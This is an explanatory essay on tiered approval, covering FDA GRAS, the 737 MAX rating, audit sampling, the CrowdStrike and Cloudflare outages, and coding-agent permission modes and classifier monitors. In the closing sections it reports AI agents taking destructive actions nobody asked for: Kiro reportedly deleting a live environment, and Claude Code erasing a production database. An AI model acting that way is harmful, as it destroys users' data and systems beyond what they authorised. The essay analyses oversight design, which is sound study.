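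For ingredients already on sale, the FDA plans to accept a shorter report that would not include the safety data at first, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*. These reports would give the agency its first list of what people are eating. Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* notes that this option would close a year after the rule took effect, and that the FDA could ask for a full notice later. Companies would have to comply with the main requirement about 20 months after the final rule came out.

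The FDA may never issue a final rule in this form. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* reports that critics doubt the agency has the legal power to require notices, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a significant legal challenge. A new act of Congress would settle whether the FDA has that power.

### Delegated ratings: the Boeing 737 MAX

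The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, but US law lets the agency delegate much of the work. Some engineers on Boeing's payroll check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres its nose tended to rise too easily. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

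Engineers rate each way a system can fail by how bad the result would be. The rating is a tier because it determines how carefully they must study the failure.

| Rating | Highest acceptable frequency | Analysis required |
|---|---|---|
| Major | About once in 100,000 flight hours | No detailed study of causes |
| Hazardous | About once in 10 million flight hours | Detailed study of what could cause the failure |
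| Catastrophic | About once in a billion flight hours | Detailed study, and no single fault may be able to cause it |

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 report on the first crash that, because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do the detailed studies that a higher rating would have required. Those studies trace a failure back to its possible causes, and would probably have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

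The rating depended on assumptions about pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had expected crews to recognise the problem easily, pull back on the control column, trim the aircraft and follow a memorised procedure. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in a real flight would also set off several alarms at once. The House committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about that session and did not tell the agency.

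MCAS also changed after Boeing first assessed it. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. Boeing reviewed the rating and kept it. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

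Three crews encountered the failure in airline service. On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. The next day the same aircraft, with a different crew, crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but two crashes are hard to reconcile with a rating based on the assumption that pilots would cope.

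Taking the rating away from Boeing might not have prevented this. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react quickly and correctly, so government engineers using the same guidance might also have called the failure "major". The better criticism of the delegation is that the FAA lacked information. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. That group had let experienced 737 pilots move to the MAX without a simulator session.

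Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Pilots must now train in a simulator.

Congress changed the delegation rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. Before it delegates findings about a critical design feature, it must also review and validate the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The manufacturer still does most of the work, but the government again judges these assumptions, which Boeing got wrong. The FAA separately took over issuing the certificate that each finished MAX needs before delivery, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these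 certificates again.

### The case for letting applicants decide

Applicants often have the necessary expertise, and regulators often have too few people. The engineers who designed a flight-control system understand it better than an official seeing it for the first time. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the FDA long held that requiring notices for food ingredients would take too many resources.

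Speed matters too, particularly when most cases are harmless. Spending one day checking each of the roughly 100,000 categorical exclusions that US agencies apply every year would take about 450 full-time outside officials. By the break-even rule, this would be worthwhile only if the checks caught enough harm to justify the staff time.

Defenders of delegation can also point out that US airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the MAX, while the FAA was delegating widely. This is fair evidence that delegation can coexist with high safety standards, but not that it caused the good record, which also owes much to training, maintenance and the investigation of every serious accident.

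The expense of accidents doesn't always make companies careful, although it is commonly argued to give them good reason to be. The two MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but when Boeing rated MCAS, a crash was a remote possibility, while deadlines and training costs were immediate. The incentive is weaker still for a company whose food ingredient slightly raises the risk of a common disease, because nobody is likely to trace the illness back to the company.

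Self-classification therefore suits cases where any harm would be modest, visible and easy to trace to whoever caused it. It is least suitable where harm would be large or hard to notice, which was one of the FDA's objections to Harrison.ai's radiology petition.

### Auditing the exempt tier

A regulator that cannot check every case can still audit some at random. If a share r of the cases in a category are harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ. When the audits find no harmful cases, the regulator can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of r that makes this chance less than 5%. This gives an upper bound on r of about 3/n.

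In the worked example of 10,000 actions, review broke even when 0.5% of actions were harmful. Setting 3/n equal to 0.5% gives n = 600. If 600 audits find no harm, the regulator can be 95% confident that harm in the exempt category is too rare to justify reviewing every action, provided that the harms are about equally severe.

If each audit costs $2,000, the same as a review did, 600 audits would cost $1.2 million. Exempting category A saved a net $14.4 million, so the regulator would spend about a twelfth of the saving to check that the exemption is sound.

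A good category can fail this test by chance. Category A had nine harmful actions among 9,000, well below the break-even rate, but a sample of 600 has a 46% chance of including at least one of them. The regulator can allow for this by planning a larger sample.

| Harmful cases allowed | Audits needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Chance that category A passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 54% |
| 1 | 950 | 76% |
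| 2 | 1,260 | 88% |

These figures hold only if auditors recognise every harmful case. If they recognise only 80%, the first sample has to grow from 600 to 750. If the harm takes ten years to appear, as it might with a food ingredient, an audit after one year may find nothing, however large the sample.

The sample also has to be random. Auditors who pick cases they suspect will find more bad ones for the same money, but they cannot use the results to estimate how common bad cases are. A regulator could do both kinds of audit. Either way, it needs to know which cases exist, and this is the strongest practical argument for requiring notice. The EU database will let an authority sample the systems that claim the exemption, but the FDA cannot sample food ingredients that companies never reported.

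Audits can deter false claims as well as measure them. With 600 audits among 9,000 actions, each applicant has a one-in-15 chance of being checked. Even if auditors caught every false claim they checked, the penalty would have to exceed $30,000 before an applicant could expect to lose money by claiming an undeserved exemption that saves it $2,000. The draft EU guidelines describe powers to check and to fine but set no minimum number of checks.

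Random audits reveal very little about rare catastrophes. At the earlier example's rate of one in 25,000, a sample of 600 actions has about a 2% chance of including one. A clean result would rule out a catastrophe rate above 0.5%, but a rate of 0.5% would still mean 45 catastrophes in 9,000 actions. The MAX made hundreds of thousands of flights and crashed twice, so an audit of 600 flights would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

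Auditing the reasoning is more useful for rare disasters. Before the first flight, someone reading Boeing's assessment of MCAS could have asked what would happen if the one sensor failed. A careful reading can reveal a danger that thousands of safe flights would not. Such an audit requires a written explanation that outsiders can obtain. In the EU, an authority can ask the provider for that explanation, but a rejected job applicant or a rival company that might have noticed a weak argument will not find it in the database.

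## Which actions by software and AI agents wait for approval

Companies that run large computer systems also sort changes into tiers, though the same company usually both proposes and approves them. In ITIL, a handbook that many IT departments follow, a "standard change" is a routine, low-risk change, such as replacing a faulty laptop with the same model, that managers approve once for all later occasions. A "normal change" needs approval each time, and an "emergency change" gets a quicker review because something has already broken. Standard changes have the same weakness as categorical exclusions, because the approval is based on past cases and the next one may differ.

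### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, a Falcon update crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

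CrowdStrike had two routes for updates. New program code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faster route was for "rapid response content", which defines the suspicious behaviour the program looks for. CrowdStrike validated each piece of content automatically, then sent it out without staging the release. Customers who stayed a version behind on code could still receive new content straight away.

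The company classed this content as configuration data, not code, but Falcon reads it inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can crash the whole machine. The file type was a poor guide to how much damage an update could do.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection, added in February 2024, that was supposed to compare 21 values when the program supplied only 20. The error did no harm for months because the tests and the first four pieces of content accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never read it. One of the two new pieces released on July 19 needed that value, but the automatic check passed it because the check was also written for 21 values. The program then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

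CrowdStrike had released the content partly because the four earlier releases had gone well. Those releases were weak evidence that this one was safe, since none of them had used the part that failed. An agency would make a similar mistake if it concluded that trenches in a marsh are harmless because trenches in dry country had been.

CrowdStrike listed six faults. Five were missing or inadequate checks and tests, and fixing any one of several of these would have prevented the crash. The sixth was the lack of a staged release. New content now goes to a small group of machines first, and CrowdStrike looks at how they behave before sending it to the next group. Customers can also choose when and where to take content updates. Staging is the most useful reform because it limits the damage even from faults nobody thought to test for.

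CrowdStrike had a good reason to use a fast route, since customers may be exposed to a new kind of attack until the content arrives. But staging the release need not have taken long, because the faulty content crashed machines soon after they received it. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

### Cloudflare's two outages

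Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had similar trouble twice in late 2025. The first outage began with a change to database permissions, according to Prince (2025), *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. Engineers made the change gradually, one part of the database at a time. But Cloudflare also used the database to produce a file that helps it recognise bots, and it sent a new copy of that file to its whole network every few minutes. The change added duplicate entries that took the file past the 200-entry limit of the software that read it, and the software failed.

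The gradual rollout thus covered the permission change but not the file that the change altered. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because whether the file was good or bad depended on which part of the database produced it. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally again after about three hours.

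The second outage, on December 5, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Cloudflare (2025) was gradually releasing a change that raised a size limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. Engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the new limit. They turned the tool off, which seemed harmless because it had no effect on customers' traffic, but they used a system that reaches every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

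The engineers had followed a standard operating procedure that had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. An exception for first-time uses would have caught the problem if someone had noticed that this was one.

After the November outage, Cloudflare had planned to release such changes more carefully, but it had not yet finished the work. It finished by May 2026, and now releases most configuration changes in stages, as it does new software, and automatically reverses any that cause trouble. On one of its services, free customers get updates first. Someone still has to identify which kinds of configuration are dangerous and add them to the system.

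Staged release works well when a fault shows up quickly and engineers can undo it. It protects much less against a leaked password or a deleted backup, because even the first mistake may be permanent.

### What coding agents do without asking

An AI coding agent carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. It asks the user for approval, through a permission prompt, mostly before actions that destroy something, can't be reversed or reach outside the project. Reading a file seldom needs approval. Editing a file inside the project often doesn't either, because developers usually keep earlier versions and can undo the edit.

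Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users choose how much to exempt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes.

| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Also editing files in the project and common file commands | Code the user will look over afterwards |
| Plan | Reading and exploring, with no edits until the user approves a plan | Studying a project before changing it |
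| Auto | Everything that passes an automatic check | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance, with all others refused | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no check | Isolated machines |

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written. It then allows most reading and any edits inside the project folder, except edits to certain protected files such as its own settings. A second AI model, called the classifier, judges nearly everything else. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from changing live systems, mass-deleting cloud storage, granting access rights or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It allows Claude to install software that the project already lists as needed.

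When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Some of these rules resemble the exceptions to a categorical exclusion. For example, before running a command that would discard any unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. This quick check separates a harmless use of the command from one that would lose work.

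Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the newest version of Claude Code, all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode. Most actions that used to wait for a person's approval now need only the classifier's.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a boundary. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. In the usual setup, Codex can read files, and can edit files and run commands in the project folder, without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Codex recommends this setup for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders, so the tier depends partly on whether mistakes can be undone.

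Some actions also wait for approval because of what they do. Codex always requires approval before using a connected app's tool that is labelled destructive. The label comes with the tool, so this is partly self-classification.

Users can hand these approvals to a second AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, that agent reviews only actions that already need approval, and anything allowed inside the sandbox runs without further review. OpenAI says the agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact.

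A sandbox adds little overhead, and its protection doesn't depend on anyone judging each command correctly. But it treats all actions inside the boundary alike, so one that destroys an afternoon's work in the project folder may get no review. Claude Code's classifier checks most commands wherever they run, which catches more kinds of mistake but makes safety depend on the classifier's accuracy. Users can combine the two, and Anthropic recommends a sandbox as an extra layer.

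### How well people review prompts

The case for prompts assumes that people read them. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave a figure of 93% in March 2026. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, asked for approval before 15.8% of its actions in a sample of interactive sessions from one week, and that users approved 97.1% of the requests.

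If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The better test is whether users notice the rare dangerous request.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

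The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic's published counts are enough to calculate how many commands both stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Another 110 got past both. The testers added little protection because they caught only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed.

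Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The study's main limit is that the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a bad command would have done them no harm. Developers might well be more careful with their own databases. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. The comparison between people and auto mode is probably more reliable than the 13.6% figure, though both could change depending on how closely people watch their own systems.

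The study also did not test how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Suppose one command in 5,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless command in 200. It would then make about 25 needless blocks for every dangerous command. That may still be worthwhile, because the agent can often try another way. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of recent sessions included at least one block, whether justified or needless.

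Anthropic's second piece of evidence came from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. The two groups of users may also have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive tasks, where a mistake is more likely to be serious, and this could explain some of the gap even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

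Too many prompts can also leave users less protected than a few would. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions, and 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with approvals switched off. Some of those users may have been working on isolated machines, where skipping approval is reasonable. Others had probably tired of approving harmless commands. If so, needless prompts led to a wide exemption that nobody had judged safe. In November 2026 Kiro added an automatic review that approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers only uncertain cases to the user.

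Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use) themselves. Someone who sees three prompts a week about a system they are responsible for is in a different position from a tester on their 50th prompt. But it is only a hope that this person will read carefully, since the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

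Some engineers already divide their work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) covers three of Anthropic's customers. Chad Kunsman of Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Kunsman weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be", which is close to the break-even rule. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reviews anything that will go to another team. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

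### Amazon and Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tool Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the story, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage mainly affected China.

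Amazon called the report inaccurate and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same disruption. According to Amazon, the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon also called a claim about a second AWS outage entirely false.

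The two sides disagree more about blame than about events. Amazon did not deny that an engineer was using Kiro, but called this a coincidence. It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a second-hand account, adds that Kiro inherited those permissions, so the deletion did not trigger the usual approval by several people.

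If that is right, the tier depended on whose account Kiro was using, and the same deletion would have needed a second person's approval if a less privileged engineer had started it. An engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon says, but an experienced engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live system to make a change. Managers may have granted broad permissions because they trusted the engineer to hesitate, and that trust does not automatically extend to an agent using the same account.

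Amazon has since required peer review for access to production.

A second dispute followed in March, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a requirement. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

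Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes internal documents that CNBC obtained. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in them that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon may never have adopted what he proposed. An early version of one document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone removed that reference before the meeting the document was written for. The evidence doesn't show how much AI contributed to the outages.

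### Action, actor or place

These cases show that a company can assign a tier to a change based on what the action is, who or what carries it out, or which system it affects.

| Tier follows | Example | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | Permanent deletion waits for approval | The rule is the same for everyone | A routine action can do unusual damage, as when Cloudflare turned off a testing tool |
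| The actor | A junior engineer needs a senior colleague's approval | It uses what is known about skill and reliability | An agent can inherit a trusted person's permissions, as reportedly happened with Kiro |
| The place | Changes to production need a second person | It tracks how much there is to lose | Someone may be wrong about which system is live |

Sorting by actor looks the weakest of the three as a main rule. Experience reduces mistakes, but the size of the loss depends on the system, not on who damages it. The FDA made a related point when it refused to treat one successful clearance as proof that a company could be trusted with its next product. The reported Amazon rule would have let through a senior engineer's AI-assisted change to a critical system while holding up a junior engineer's change to a trivial one.

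Whether a person or an agent is acting still matters for setting limits. A company can give an agent its own account with fewer permissions than its user has, so some actions stay blocked even if the user approves them.

Where an action takes place is usually the best guide to the possible loss, L. Peer review for production and Treadwell's "controlled friction" both use it. OpenAI also uses it when its own staff run Codex, allowing network connections to expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. But such a rule only works if the agent correctly identifies the system it is acting on. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. A setup mistake made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to delete, and the agent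 erased years of course data, which Grigorev recovered with help from AWS.

Someone had to check that the supposed duplicates were duplicates. Reading the command more carefully might not have saved the data, because deleting duplicates is sensible. A backup that the agent could not reach would have made the mistake much less serious even without that check.

Claude Code's rules consider the action, where it happens, and who owns what it affects. Claude can delete a job that it created earlier in the same session, but the classifier blocks it from deleting something important that it did not create unless the user named it. Ownership is a good proxy for risk, because an agent that made something an hour ago probably knows what it is for and can remove it with little loss. The rule would also have applied to Grigorev's database, which had existed for years.

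### When permitted steps add up

Rules that judge one action at a time can miss harm that several actions cause together. At Cloudflare in November 2025, changing the database permissions and sending out a new file every few minutes were each reasonable, but together they caused an outage. Nobody intended this, so a rule against deliberately splitting up an action to avoid review would not have helped.

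An agent can combine routine actions into a harmful result much faster than a person can. For example, it might rename a setting, update the program that reads it and publish the result. Each step is routine, but together they can leave a live service relying on a setting that no longer exists. Small risks also add up when the steps are unrelated. If each exempt action had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing serious damage, an agent that took 1,000 of them overnight would have about a 10% chance of causing serious damage at least once.

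One remedy is to judge a step by its later effects. Claude Code lets an agent edit project files and send its changes to the shared copy of the project without asking for approval, but the classifier blocks a change that would expose secrets when another system runs it. The classifier must therefore predict the later step, which is harder than recognising a dangerous command.

Another approach is to review the whole series of actions. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a second agent, the classifier checks the task before it starts, each action along the way, and the full history at the end. If the last check raises a concern, Claude Code attaches a warning to the results. The warning comes too late to prevent the actions, but it can stop anyone from building on them.

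A person can also approve a plan before the work begins. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people read plans more carefully than prompts. A plan shows how the steps fit together, and one decision about it can replace dozens of prompts. But the agent writes the plan before doing the work, so after an unexpected error it may add a step that the user never saw.
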